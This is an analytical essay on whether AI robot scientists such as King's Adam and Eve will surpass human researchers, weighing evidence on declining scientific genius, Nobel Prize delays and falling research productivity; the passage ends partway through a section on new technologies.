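# Will AI surpass human scientists? The argument from declining genius and the robot scientist programme

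## What is claimed, and how does the argument run?

Automated science is the attempt to build machines that do research themselves, from forming a hypothesis to testing it by experiment and drawing a conclusion. It began about sixty years ago. In the 1960s and 1970s a group at Stanford University wrote DENDRAL, a program for analysing mass spectrometer data, because they wanted instruments that could look for signs of life on Mars without a chemist. According to Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, that task was beyond the technology of the day. Machines have since made their own, mostly small, discoveries, and some of their builders expect them to become better at science than humans.

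Ross King, a professor at the University of Cambridge and at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, states that expectation most plainly. In AIhub's *What I've learned from 25 years of automated science*, an interview of 30 March 2026 that Robohub reprinted on 14 April, he predicted that AI systems will keep improving and "sooner or later overtake humans in science". King had the idea of automating research in the late 1990s, while in his first academic post, at Aberystwyth in Wales. His group's first machine, Adam, found out what some yeast genes do, and in 2009 his team presented it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. Its successor, Eve, works on drug discovery. King also helps to organise the Nobel Turing Challenge, which aims to produce an AI that makes Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050. His forecast draws on detailed knowledge of these machines,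 but he also has a stake in their success, having spent most of his career on them.

### Some terms

A robot scientist combines AI with laboratory robots. In *Automating Science* (2018), King, Schuler Costa and colleagues defined it as a system that generates hypotheses to explain observations, devises experiments to test them, runs the experiments with the robots, interprets the results and repeats the cycle.

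The loop is closed when no person has to step in between those stages. In a 2023 essay for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, King and Zenil add that the result must enter the machine's store of knowledge and affect the next round. A laboratory that works through a fixed queue of tests overnight does not qualify. In practice, loops are closed to different degrees. Adam often broke down and needed a technician, though its hypotheses did not depend on human thought. People also still curate the data and decide what counts as a satisfactory explanation, as Zenil, Tegner, King and colleagues note in *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a review that a journal accepted in January 2026.

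A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. Given tools, it can search the literature, write code or plan an experiment. In an opinion piece of February 2024, King argued that language models could give robot scientists both knowledge and new hypotheses. He was less troubled than most users by the models' false statements, because in science an experiment can settle whether a statement is true. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that his group has since connected Eve to language models.

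The philosopher Thomas Kuhn distinguished normal science from revolutionary science. Normal science solves puzzles within an accepted framework, such as finding the gene for a known enzyme. Revolutionary science replaces the framework, as relativity did. King and colleagues conceded in 2018 that no existing robot scientist could do revolutionary science, but added that very few human scientists can either.

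Research productivity is the rate of progress per unit of research effort. Economists often write it as one half of a product:

growth = effective researchers × research productivity

Here "effective researchers" means research spending divided by a scientist's wage. If the number of effective researchers doubles and growth stays the same, research productivity has halved. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measure research productivity this way and find that it has fallen sharply. The OECD's *AI and scientific productivity*, an essay on science policy, lists several other meanings of "research productivity", including the papers and grants that scientists produce, the rate of important discoveries, and the number of successful innovations. The essay criticises people for switching between these meanings without saying so.

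### The argument, step by step

King made his case in conversation and did not number its parts. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows.

1. Scientific ability is a continuum. It stretches from simple research, through what most scientists do, up to Newton and Einstein, with no sharp break on the way.
2. Machines already stand on this continuum.
3. Faster computers, better algorithms and better data will move them up it.
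4. Human research yields less and less per scientist.
5. So machines will sooner or later overtake people.

King models AI's progress in science on the history of chess and Go, in which programs started as poor players and eventually beat the world champions.

Continual improvement does not guarantee that machines will overtake human scientists, because a quantity can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. A runner who covers half the remaining distance to a wall each minute, for example, never passes it. To get from improvement to overtaking, King says that if there is no sharp cutoff, "there's nothing stopping them" from getting better and better. But an unbroken continuum shows only that no gap blocks the path. We need evidence about the machines to know whether the methods that carried them up the lower part of the continuum will also carry them up the rest.

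It is also hard to say where on the continuum a machine stands. King and colleagues themselves described robot scientists in 2018 as a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities. The robots were better than people at logical and probabilistic reasoning and could repeat a task for days without error, but they were less adaptable and understood less. Such a machine is above every human scientist in some respects and below nearly all of them in others, so anyone who gives it a single position must decide how much each ability counts.

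### How the wording changed

The continuum is the oldest part of the argument. When Adam's results appeared in April 2009, King told Ghose in *Robo-researcher* that research ranges from the really basic work Adam had done to the work of Einstein and Newton, with most human scientists somewhere in the middle. He said he saw no reason why machines should not keep getting better at it. He told TIME that a computer would one day make a discovery akin to special relativity. He gave no sign of thinking that human science was in trouble. In Aberystwyth University's *First science discovery for robot* (2009), he said he hoped for teams of human and robot scientists, and he gave greater efficiency as a reason for automation.

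Two years later King was more guarded. In the *Scientific American* article, which he wrote himself, he said a key question was whether robots would ever reach paradigm-shifting insights or stay with routine inquiries. He cited two Nobel laureates in physics who disagreed. Philip Anderson doubted that automation could reach paradigm-shifting science, while Frank Wilczek expected that in a hundred years the best physicist would be a machine. King concluded, "Time will tell who is correct."

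By 2018 the remark about a continuum had become an explicit argument. King and colleagues asserted that scientific ability, like chess ability, falls along a range. If so, they concluded, advances in technology and in the understanding of science will probably produce ever-smarter robot scientists. That conclusion is weaker than the claim that robots will overtake human scientists. King and Zenil went further in 2023, saying that hardware, software and data would drive the improvement of robot scientists until they reached the level of the "Grand Masters" of science, by whom they meant Newton, Darwin and Einstein.

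In the 2026 interview, King maintained all of this and added that there is evidence that humans "are getting worse at science", citing a decrease in the average economic benefit per scientist. None of his statements from 2009, 2011, 2018 or 2023 bases the forecast on a decline.

### What the decline adds

The argument went seventeen years without the fourth premise and still works without it. If machines start 60 points below people on an invented scale and climb 2 points a year, they catch up after 60 / 2 = 30 years if human ability stays the same, and after 60 / (2 + 1) = 20 years if it falls by 1 point a year. Human decline makes machines catch up sooner, but they catch up either way if they keep improving. If they stall 10 points short, they could still overtake people through human decline alone, but that is hardly what King has in mind.

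The sum also assumes that both numbers measure the same thing, but King's evidence measures benefit per scientist, which is not the same as ability. Scientists as able as their predecessors will achieve less if the problems left to them are harder, and Bloom and colleagues describe their finding as ideas getting harder to find. On that reading, people are not getting worse at science. Machines that took over the same problems would meet the same difficulty, so the crossing would come no sooner.

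Experts also disagree about whether there is a decline. The OECD essay cites a survey of experts for the European Commission in which only 15% thought that research productivity had fallen over the past decade, and more than half thought that it had risen. King and Zenil wrote in 2023 that science has no universally agreed measure of progress or productivity. Neither the survey of opinion nor the point about method refutes the economists' figures, but together they make the fourth premise, which is the least necessary part of the argument, also the most disputed.

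The decline does supply a motive for building robot scientists. In 2024 King wrote that the best hope of dealing with climate change, pandemics, poverty and cancer is to make science more productive, and that combining AI with laboratory automation is the only feasible way to do so. If each scientist yields less every year, the case for building robot scientists becomes more urgent, but the robots are no more likely to work. According to the OECD essay, people who promote a new technology tend to identify pressing problems that only their technology can solve, and King's reasoning fits that pattern. This is a reason to look for evidence of the problem from people who do not build robots, though it does not prove that King is wrong about it.

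The claim that the benefit per scientist is falling is easy to confuse with Simonton's claim about genius. Simonton (2013), a psychologist at the University of California, Davis, argued in *Scientific genius is extinct* that the natural sciences may never again produce a genius, by which he meant someone whose ideas are original, useful and surprising, and who founds or overturns a discipline. He did not say that science was slowing down, and Live Science's *Is Scientific Genius Extinct?* quotes him as expecting further advances that "build on what is already known".

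Either thesis could be true and the other false. Simonton wrote that a single new genius would prove him wrong, but one more genius among millions of researchers need not change the average. Productivity could also rise for decades through steady improvements to batteries and vaccines without anyone founding a new discipline. The two theses also have different implications for King's forecast. If average productivity falls, a machine has to do less to match a typical researcher's output. If genius is extinct, machines would have no living Einstein to compete with, but Einstein's own work would be as hard to equal as before.

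### Three meanings of "surpass"

King's word "overtake" could refer to at least three different achievements.

Once somebody else has chosen the question, a machine might do a given research task, such as analysing the data or picking the next experiment, better than a person does. In 2026 King said that machines already analyse small sets of data better than humans would, and that they often have better ideas within constrained spaces. But a machine that does single tasks well may not do whole research projects well. In October 2025 Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* described a study of 57 AI agents that completed specific scientific tasks about 70% of the time, but whole projects, from the idea to the final report, only 1% of the time. The figures show how large the gap between the two abilities can be, though newer models have since replaced those agents, so they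 don't measure what current AI can do.

Machines might also produce more science in total, mostly because there could be so many of them. King and Zenil point out that once one robot scientist exists, thousands or even millions could quickly follow, each working day and night. A million machines with the talent of an average doctoral student might outproduce the world's laboratories, even if none of them was remarkable. They would need materials and robots as well as software, and King insists that brilliant ideas are pointless if nobody can test them in the laboratory. Producing more science also doesn't necessarily mean being able to discover a wider range of things. In the 2023 preprint of their review, Zenil and colleagues treat the time a discovery takes separately from the region of knowledge that people, machines or the two together could ever cover.

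The most demanding meaning is that a machine matches or beats the greatest individual scientists. King meant this in 2009 when he spoke of special relativity, and again in 2024 when he said the Nobel Turing Challenge aims for discovery at a level "comparable, and possibly superior to the best human scientists". Greater numbers may not help meet this standard, because a thousand competent researchers are not obviously equal to one Einstein.

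The premises support different meanings of "surpass". The continuum that ends with Newton and Einstein concerns individual greatness. Benefit per scientist measures output, not how good the best scientist is. Evidence that a machine did well on a set task directly supports only claims about performance on tasks. So even if every premise is true, the argument may establish less than its conclusion seems to claim.

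### King's reservations

In the same interview, King said that AI does not yet have "the big picture" or see deep analogies. He gave the example of Einstein's 1905 paper, which starts from a philosophical puzzle about electricity and magnets, and said that AI systems are nowhere near clever enough for anything like that. He expects them to choose their own research questions eventually, but not soon. He also doubts that language models alone will be enough, though he admits that he did not expect them to work as well as they do.

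He also said that AI on its own is not better than humans "yet", but that a human with AI is better than a human alone. It follows that a human with AI is also better than AI alone, as King had hoped in 2011 and 2018. In September 2026, when his group announced the new work with Eve, King and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova stressed that autonomous AI will "for now" augment scientists rather than replace them. King called human scientists essential for setting priorities and judging what a result means.

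None of this contradicts the forecast, because "yet" and "for now" both allow for it. Other researchers expect human scientists to be needed for longer. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey published on 4 December, expect people to remain central to framing problems and to critical judgment in future research systems. King's College London's *AI could soon run science itself, researchers suggest* (2026) reports that the review King co-signed treats collaboration as both the most realistic and the most desirable outcome.

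Collaboration also changes the comparison between AI and human scientists, because scientists who use machines improve as the machines do. A machine that outperforms an unaided person does not necessarily outperform a person working with a machine. It would do so only when the human partner had nothing left to add. In 2023 Zenil and colleagues wrote that the performance of each combination was still unknown, and that the mixed team might be the most productive.

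## Has scientific genius died out?

King puts Newton and Einstein at the top of his continuum. Simonton argued in 2013 that nobody is likely to join them, because the natural sciences no longer offer the opportunities that made earlier scientists geniuses.

### Simonton's argument

Many scientists have original and useful ideas, but Simonton reserves the term "genius" for those whose ideas are also surprising, meaning that they do more than extend a field's existing expertise. His example is special relativity, which discarded Newton's absolute space and time and forced authors to rewrite introductory textbooks. A chemist who develops a better catalyst by known methods would not qualify, even if the catalyst is valuable.

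Galileo founded a discipline, telescopic astronomy, and Darwin overturned one when many biologists still believed that species had been fixed since the Creation. Simonton thinks scientists no longer have the opportunity to do either.

Simonton doubts that anyone will found another basic discipline, because he sees no subject left for one. Scientists can now study the first seconds of the universe and the shortest-lived particles, and he finds it hard to imagine that they have overlooked a phenomenon that deserves its own discipline alongside astronomy, physics, chemistry and biology. He says that every new discipline for more than a century has been a hybrid, such as biochemistry or astrophysics. But Galileo's discipline also combined a new optical instrument with an already ancient science, so a rule against hybrids comes close to excluding Simonton's own example. His difficulty imagining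 an overlooked phenomenon is also weak evidence that none exists, since people can rarely imagine one until somebody finds it.

Simonton's account of scientific revolutions relies on Kuhn, who held that a field accepts a new framework only in a crisis, when it has accumulated findings it cannot explain. One such finding came in 1887, when Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. Relativity later explained the result. Simonton sees only minor unresolved problems in most natural sciences today, with the possible exception of theoretical physics, which cannot yet combine gravity with the other three forces of nature.

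A crisis is easier to recognise afterwards, though. In 1894, seven years after his ether experiment, Michelson said in a speech in Chicago that physicists had already discovered the more important fundamental laws and facts. Einstein published special relativity eleven years later. Michelson missed a crisis that his own experiment had helped to cause, so Simonton could have missed one too.

Simonton adds that Einstein wrote his 1905 papers alone while working at a patent office, whereas much leading research now comes from large, well-funded teams. The shift to teams is relevant to who will make the next scientific revolution, but not to whether one is still possible. A team of a thousand could overthrow a theory even if no member were a genius.

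He also tries to prevent some misreadings. He thinks that, at worst, progress in some disciplines will approach a limit of precision, much as Olympic champions now break records by fractions of a second. He does not think scientists have become less intelligent. Because there is so much more to learn, becoming a first-rate researcher today may take more intelligence than being a genius did in the seventeenth century. He accepts that brilliant people will keep proposing new frameworks, but he thinks other scientists are unlikely to adopt them.

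In *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?*, a longer version of the essay, Simonton puts the chance of acceptance close to zero. He cites Stephen Wolfram, the main designer of the Mathematica software, whose 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* did not bring about the revolution it promised. This single case is weak evidence, since Wolfram's ideas may have failed on their merits.

The longer version also describes what would prove Simonton wrong. A physicist could do it with a "theory of everything" that unified the four forces, made surprising and testable predictions, needed few assumptions, and forced extensive changes to introductory textbooks, not just to graduate courses. A grand unified theory in psychology, sociology or economics would also count if it met comparable conditions. The thesis can therefore be refuted, but only slowly, because experimenters need years to test a theory and textbooks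 change later still. A genius at work in 2013 might not have passed these tests yet.

### A chemist's reply

Ashutosh Jogalekar, a chemist, answered Simonton in Scientific American the same week with *Is the age of scientific genius over?* He conceded that scientists can discover the neutron or natural selection only once, and he agreed that nobody is likely to found a new basic discipline in the next few decades.

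He disagreed about revolutions, because he thought Simonton was looking for them only at the most fundamental level. Biologists know the parts of the brain and have a fair idea of how those parts connect, but they have no theory that links neurons to larger structures and to behaviour. The biologist Sydney Brenner expected the next revolution to be a theory of biology that runs from molecules in the cell to human behaviour. Such a theory could transform biology without changing anything in physics or chemistry. It might not need a Kuhnian crisis either, because it would supply a missing explanation rather than resolve a stubborn anomaly. Simonton partly allows for this in his longer version, where he accepts that a unified theory of psychology is possible.

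Jogalekar was less hopeful about lone experimenters, since no individual could build the Large Hadron Collider. But he thought a theorist working alone could still find an explanation in a huge collaboration's data that everyone else had missed. He also argued that "collective genius" is thriving, citing Foldit, an online game in which players work out the shapes of proteins. This is good news for science, but in making the argument Jogalekar largely concedes Simonton's point about individuals.

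### Lagrange and Horgan

The idea that the great discoveries are used up was around long before Simonton. Today in Science History's *Count Joseph-Louis de Lagrange* credits the mathematician Lagrange, who died in 1813, with calling Newton the greatest of geniuses and also the most fortunate, because there is only one system of the world to establish. Einstein showed that Newton's system was not final, but Lagrange had noticed that greatness depends on what is left to find as well as on talent.

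John Horgan, a science journalist, made the best-known modern version of the argument in his 1996 book *The End of Science*. He restated it in 2015 in *Was I Wrong about “The End of Science”?*. He argued that the scientific picture of the world is largely true, so most new knowledge will add detail to it without forcing radical revisions. Science may never be able to answer the big questions that remain, such as how life began and how matter makes a mind. He expected frustrated scientists to turn to "ironic science", his term for speculation that nobody can confirm. His main example is string theory, which describes matter as made of tiny strings. He noted in Edge's *Why I Think Science Is Ending* that probing the strings directly would take an accelerator 1,000 light years around.

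Simonton says he does not endorse Horgan's thesis, but their views are closer than that suggests. Both expect scientists to keep learning a great deal within the existing framework. Horgan is more pessimistic mainly because he thinks the deepest questions may be unanswerable.

Scientists attacked the book from the start. At a public event in New York in November 1996, the biologist Stephen Jay Gould called its thesis "ridiculous", and the physicist Edward Witten predicted that the next 35 years would be one of the greatest periods of theoretical physics. The entomologist Thomas Eisner liked the book but thought that Horgan had confused science with the search for universal truths. Eisner counted the dance of the honeybee and the echolocation of bats as real discoveries, even though they concern only one or a few species. His objection does not count against Simonton's argument, because Simonton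 never denied that scientists would make more discoveries of that kind.

Horgan has had some success as a forecaster. In 2002 he bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for string theory or any other unified theory by 2020, and he won. In 2015, the closest thing to a counterexample he admitted was the discovery, in the late 1990s, that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. But Kaku would have lost the bet whether the field was finished or only stalled. Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* quotes the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who complains that theorists have kept to the same flawed methods for 40 years and is frustrated because she believes "there is more to discover".

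Horgan has since wavered. Horgan (2023) wrote in *My Doubts about The End of Science* that studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics had shaken his belief that science has an accurate map of reality. Experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space or time, and physics now seemed to him "ripe for revolution". Yet Horgan (2026) decided in *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science* that his book had not been pessimistic enough. He also doubted that AI would lead to genuine breakthroughs, citing his students' dependence on it and the many poor AI-written papers, but neither is much evidence about whether a machine can make a discovery.

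### Counting exceptional scientists

Counting papers, as some researchers have done, can't settle whether scientific genius has died out, because a field can double its output of papers without producing a single genius. Derek de Solla Price, who studied the growth of science, predicted about sixty years ago that limited resources would end its rapid progress. Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *The Scientization of Science 1900–2020*, call this "a strikingly false prediction", since researchers now publish 3.5 million papers a year in science, technology, engineering, mathematics and medicine.

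Sornette and Cauwels (2020), in *Are 'Flow of Ideas' and 'Research Productivity' in Secular Decline?*, counted exceptional people instead. According to a review for the OECD by the economist Matt Clancy, they used two reference works, the *Krebs Encyclopedia of Scientific Principles* and *Asimov's Chronology of Science and Discovery*, to count exceptional scientists in physics and the life sciences, then compared the count with the size of the population. Their series cover continental Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States from 1750 to 1988. Clancy reports that the number of exceptional scientists per head rose until roughly 1950 and has fallen since. In Sornette and Cauwels's terms, "research productivity" has declined since the early 1950s and the "flow of ideas" since the early 1970s.

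Population growth alone can produce such a fall. Suppose a population of 100 million has 100 exceptional scientists, or one per million. If the population doubles and the number of exceptional scientists rises to 150, the rate drops to 0.75 per million. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, found across many measures of progress that per-head figures tend to slow down while totals usually do well. The per-head rate matters for judging whether a larger society gets proportionately more out of science, but it matters less for Simonton's thesis, because extinction means a total of zero, and a rate can fall for centuries without the total reaching zero.

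Another difficulty is delayed recognition. Clancy notes that the sources end in 2008, so they miss anyone whose importance became clear later, and that Sornette and Cauwels tried to correct for this statistically. The problem is worst for the 1970s and 1980s, but it can hardly explain a downturn that began in the early 1950s, because scientists of that decade had plenty of time to get into the reference books.

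The growth of teams is harder to dismiss. Ernest Rutherford announced the atomic nucleus in a 1911 paper he wrote alone, whereas the two 2012 papers announcing the Higgs particle had about a thousand authors each, as UnHerd recounts. An encyclopedia compiler can credit Rutherford with discovering the nucleus but can't credit any one person with detecting the Higgs. So the number of people counted as exceptional could fall even if the number of great discoveries did not.

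The count also depends on judgments about which scientists to include in two books. Those judgments were made with hindsight, when it was known which ideas had become the foundations of later work. By then, other scientists had spent several decades building on work from the 1920s, but had had less time to build on work from the 1980s.

### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Patrick Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, compared discoveries instead of counting people. For a 2018 article in *The Atlantic*, they showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. A physicist might choose between the discovery of the neutron and that of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Nanopolitan's *Annals of ranking* (2018) quotes the details for physics, in which 93 physicists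 from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs, about 15 each. Collison and Nielsen assigned each discovery to the decade when it was made, rather than when it won the prize, and scored each decade by how often its discoveries beat those of other decades.

The physicists preferred the period from the 1910s to the 1930s, when their predecessors were working out quantum mechanics. The 1960s also did well, but scores then declined. In chemistry and medicine, Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder*, discoveries from the second half of the twentieth century ranked above those from the first half, with no obvious trend within the second half. Of the three fields, only physics therefore fits the idea that the greatest discoveries are in the past. This is awkward for Simonton, who names physics, the field with the clearest decline, as a possible exception.

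Clancy thinks that even the flat results suggest a problem. The numbers of papers and scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the prize committees had more candidates to choose from. The best discovery from a larger pool should be more impressive, just as the tallest person in a crowd of 10,000 will usually be taller than the tallest in a crowd of 100. But the scientists surveyed did not rate the later prizewinning discoveries as more impressive. Clancy concludes that discoveries of a given size have become harder to make, without claiming that genius has declined.

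His reasoning assumes that the Nobel Prizes pick out the best of the whole pool, but they cover only part of science, as Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack point out in *Work honored by Nobel prizes clusters heavily in a few scientific fields*. If much of the growth in research took place in fields that rarely win, the pool of potential winners grew more slowly than the total number of papers suggests. Hindsight also affects the survey. Physicists learn quantum mechanics as students and use it in nearly everything they do, so its founding discoveries may seem important partly because they came early.

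The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s. Only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won a Nobel Prize by 2018. Collison and Nielsen call this shortage "itself suggestive" in the passage quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They are more hopeful about a remedy than Simonton, who thinks there are no new basic fields left to find. They think science may have stayed too focused on established fields, and they hope new ones will raise major new questions.

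### Longer waits for the Nobel Prize

The shortage of recent winners is part of a longer trend. *The Nobel Prize delay* (Becattini, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2014) measured the time between the most relevant publication behind each prize and the award itself.

| Field | Within 10 years, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | Over 20 years, before 1940 | Over 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
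| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

Clancy found a similar pattern in another dataset. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the papers that won prizes in a typical year were less than 20 years old. By 2015, the figure was close to 50%.

A falling supply of great discoveries would explain this, because the committees would have to go further back to find worthy winners. A backlog would also explain it. Suppose scientists make two prizeworthy discoveries a year and a committee honours one a year, in order. In year 40 it honours the fortieth discovery, which dates from year 20. The wait has grown from nothing to 20 years, although the rate of discovery never changed.

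The committees have another reason to wait. Alfred Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year, but Lindahl points out in *Science Has Partly Outgrown Nobel's Vision Of The Prizes* that the committees must also make sure a result has been well tested and accepted. Testing can take decades. Theorists predicted the Higgs particle in the 1960s, and experimenters found it in 2012, a year before the prize.

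Becattini and colleagues nevertheless favoured a falling supply. They started from the fact that the wait was growing at different speeds in different fields, and fitted an exponential curve to the data:

wait = c × e^(αt)

Here t is the year of the award, c is a constant and α is the growth rate. They estimated α at 0.012 for physics and 0.008 for chemistry and medicine, so the wait doubles about every 58 years in physics (0.693 / 0.012) and every 87 years in the other two. They argued that longer lives, longer training and larger numbers of scientists should affect all fields about equally, and so cannot explain why the wait grew faster in physics. They took the difference as a sign that breakthroughs are becoming rarer, though they accepted that a backlog could also produce it. Later figures weaken this argument. In Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking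 Research*, the average wait over a decade was longest in chemistry, at 30 years, and shortest in medicine, at 26, so the average for physics was within four years of both.

Becattini and colleagues doubted the backlog explanation partly because committees can honour recent work ahead of older discoveries, as they did with work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Clancy makes the same point with Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who won the 2020 chemistry prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR less than a decade after their main discoveries. He thinks this suggests that the committees still reward recent work quickly when they consider it important enough. If so, the long waits mean that they consider fewer recent discoveries that important.

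Becattini and colleagues add that if breakthroughs were as frequent as ever, there should have been recent advances on the scale of relativity, and there seem to have been none. This is a judgement about recent science, much like Simonton's, and it does not follow from the waiting times. The prizes are also a doubtful way to look for such advances, because Einstein won his Nobel Prize for his work on the photoelectric effect, not relativity.

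## Does a researcher achieve less than in the past?

Nobel Prizes go to a few exceptional scientists, but King's claim that humans are getting worse at science is about the average scientist, since he bases it on a fall in the economic benefit per scientist. The best-known evidence for such a fall comes from the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who compared the progress of several technologies with the amount of research behind it. The figures below are from their 2017 working paper, and the 2020 journal version has the same main result.

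### The growth equation

Bloom and colleagues start from the equation growth = effective researchers × research productivity. The equation defines research productivity, so no data could contradict it, but data can show whether research productivity stays constant. Many models of economic growth assume that it does. In a model that Paul Romer published in 1990, a fixed number of researchers can improve technology by the same percentage every year, forever. Jones objected in 1995 that research effort in the United States had grown enormously while the growth rate had stayed about the same or fallen.

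A more general equation allows for both possibilities:

growth of A = a × S × A^(−b)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the number of bushels a farmer harvests per acre, S is the number of effective researchers, and a is a constant. Research productivity is a × A^(−b), so when A rises by 1%, research productivity falls by about b%. If b is 0, research productivity never changes, as in Romer's model. If b is 0.2, doubling A cuts research productivity to 87% of its old level (2^(−0.2) = 0.87). If b is 3.4, doubling A cuts it to about 9%.

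The number of effective researchers is research spending divided by a scientist's wage, so it can differ from the number of scientists employed. Clancy gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. It has 1,000 effective researchers in both years. If half the budget pays for salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists each time, but its budget for equipment and materials has risen from $10 million to $40 million. If equipment costs had risen even more, the number of effective researchers would have grown with no new scientists. So a fall in research productivity means that each salary's worth of spending buys less progress, which is not quite the same as each scientist achieving less.

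Dividing by the wage also has an advantage. If laboratories expand by hiring less talented people at lower pay, each new recruit adds less to the count.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

The most famous case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. According to Bloom and colleagues, sustaining that growth now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The figure depends on which companies' spending counts as chip research, but even their most conservative industry-wide estimate is an eightfold rise.

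They repeated the calculation for crops, medicine, companies and the whole US economy.

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Years of life saved, breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | – |
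| Years of life saved, heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Sales of US firms | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |

In nearly every case, people did far more research and got about the same rate of improvement or a lower one. Cotton is an exception, since research productivity for its yields rose slightly between 1969 and 2009 if the count includes work on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the paper's fame more to the broad pattern than to its test of growth models.

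For medicine, Bloom and colleagues used a rougher measure of effort, the number of publications, because they could not easily find research spending for each disease. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006 the figure was just over one. But trials vary in how much work they take, and the result depends heavily on which publications are counted. For all cancers together, research productivity fell nearly fivefold between 1975 and 2006 if only trials count, but hardly at all if every publication counts. Productivity also rose until the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas in a field may become easier to find before they become harder.

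New drugs are a more familiar measure of research output. According to Clancy, Jack Scannell, who studies the productivity of drug research, found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research has fallen sharply, as has the financial return on health research overall. In Bloom and colleagues' own series, which divides spending by wages, research productivity fell to a low of an eleventh of its 1970 level in 2007, then recovered to about a fifth. But a count of drugs gives a minor variant the same weight as a cure, which is partly why Bloom and colleagues turned to years of life saved.

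For firms, they used records of US-listed companies and treated growth in sales, staff or market value as a sign of new ideas. Among the 149 firms they could follow across four decades, research productivity measured by sales fell 40-fold. Their main sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank, but including those decades makes little difference. Clancy adds that Boeing and Hünermund found the same pattern among firms in China and Germany. But sales are a poor measure of ideas, since a firm can sell more by taking the same product into a bigger market.

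### Percentages or steps

Whether these figures show a decline depends partly on how one measures progress. Clancy gives the example of corn. Between 1980 and 2008, American farmers raised their yields by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, while the country's total agricultural research stayed roughly constant. That annual gain was 1.5% when the yield was 100 bushels per acre, but only 1% when it reached 150. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if progress is measured in percentage growth, but did not fall if it is measured in bushels.

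The general equation shows where the two views part. Multiplying both sides by A turns percentage growth into an absolute step:

yearly step in A = a × S × A^(1−b)

If b is exactly 1, A drops out of the right-hand side, and a fixed number of researchers adds the same number of bushels every year, as in Clancy's example. If b is between 0 and 1, each researcher adds a smaller percentage than in the past but a larger absolute amount. Researchers achieve less by both measures only if b is above 1.

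For chips, b is 0.2, so a researcher achieves less when measured by percentage growth but more when measured by transistors added. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each effective researcher was adding more than 100,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. It would be odd to call this a collapse in what a researcher achieves, even though keeping up the percentage growth had become much harder.

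The other cases are less favourable to human researchers. Corn yields roughly doubled over the period, so the 12-fold fall in research productivity becomes about sixfold when measured in bushels. This is worse than in Clancy's example because Bloom and colleagues count only research aimed at corn yields, and that research grew quickly while agricultural research as a whole did not. For the US economy, total factor productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, enough to triple in 75 years, so the 41-fold fall becomes about 14-fold. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured absolute gains from the start, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, and they still found large declines in most cases.

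Economists use percentages because they want to explain why living standards have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for so long. In their models, a new idea raises income by a certain proportion rather than a number of dollars. Bloom and colleagues concede that this is only a convenient definition, and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. He accepted that each innovation now does less for human well-being, but thought this unsurprising now that society is so much richer.

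King's "economic benefit per scientist" suggests another measure, the money that each scientist's work adds. Suppose an economy of $1 trillion has 1,000 effective researchers and grows by 2% a year. It gains $20 billion, or $20 million per researcher. If it later reaches $10 trillion, has 10,000 effective researchers and still grows by 2%, it gains $200 billion, again $20 million per researcher. Research productivity has fallen tenfold, but the monetary benefit per researcher has not changed. The US economy would have had to become 41 times larger since the 1930s to cancel out the measured fall. It grew less than that, so King is probably right that the benefit has declined, but the decline is much smaller than the headline figure.

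### New technologies

Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel raised a different objection in 2021, arguing that technological progress consists mainly of inventing new kinds of technology, not improving old ones. Clancy gives the example of people building cars instead of breeding faster horses. If research on each technology yields less over time but researchers keep moving to new ones, studies of single technologies will show a decline everywhere, even though research as a whole is as productive as ever.

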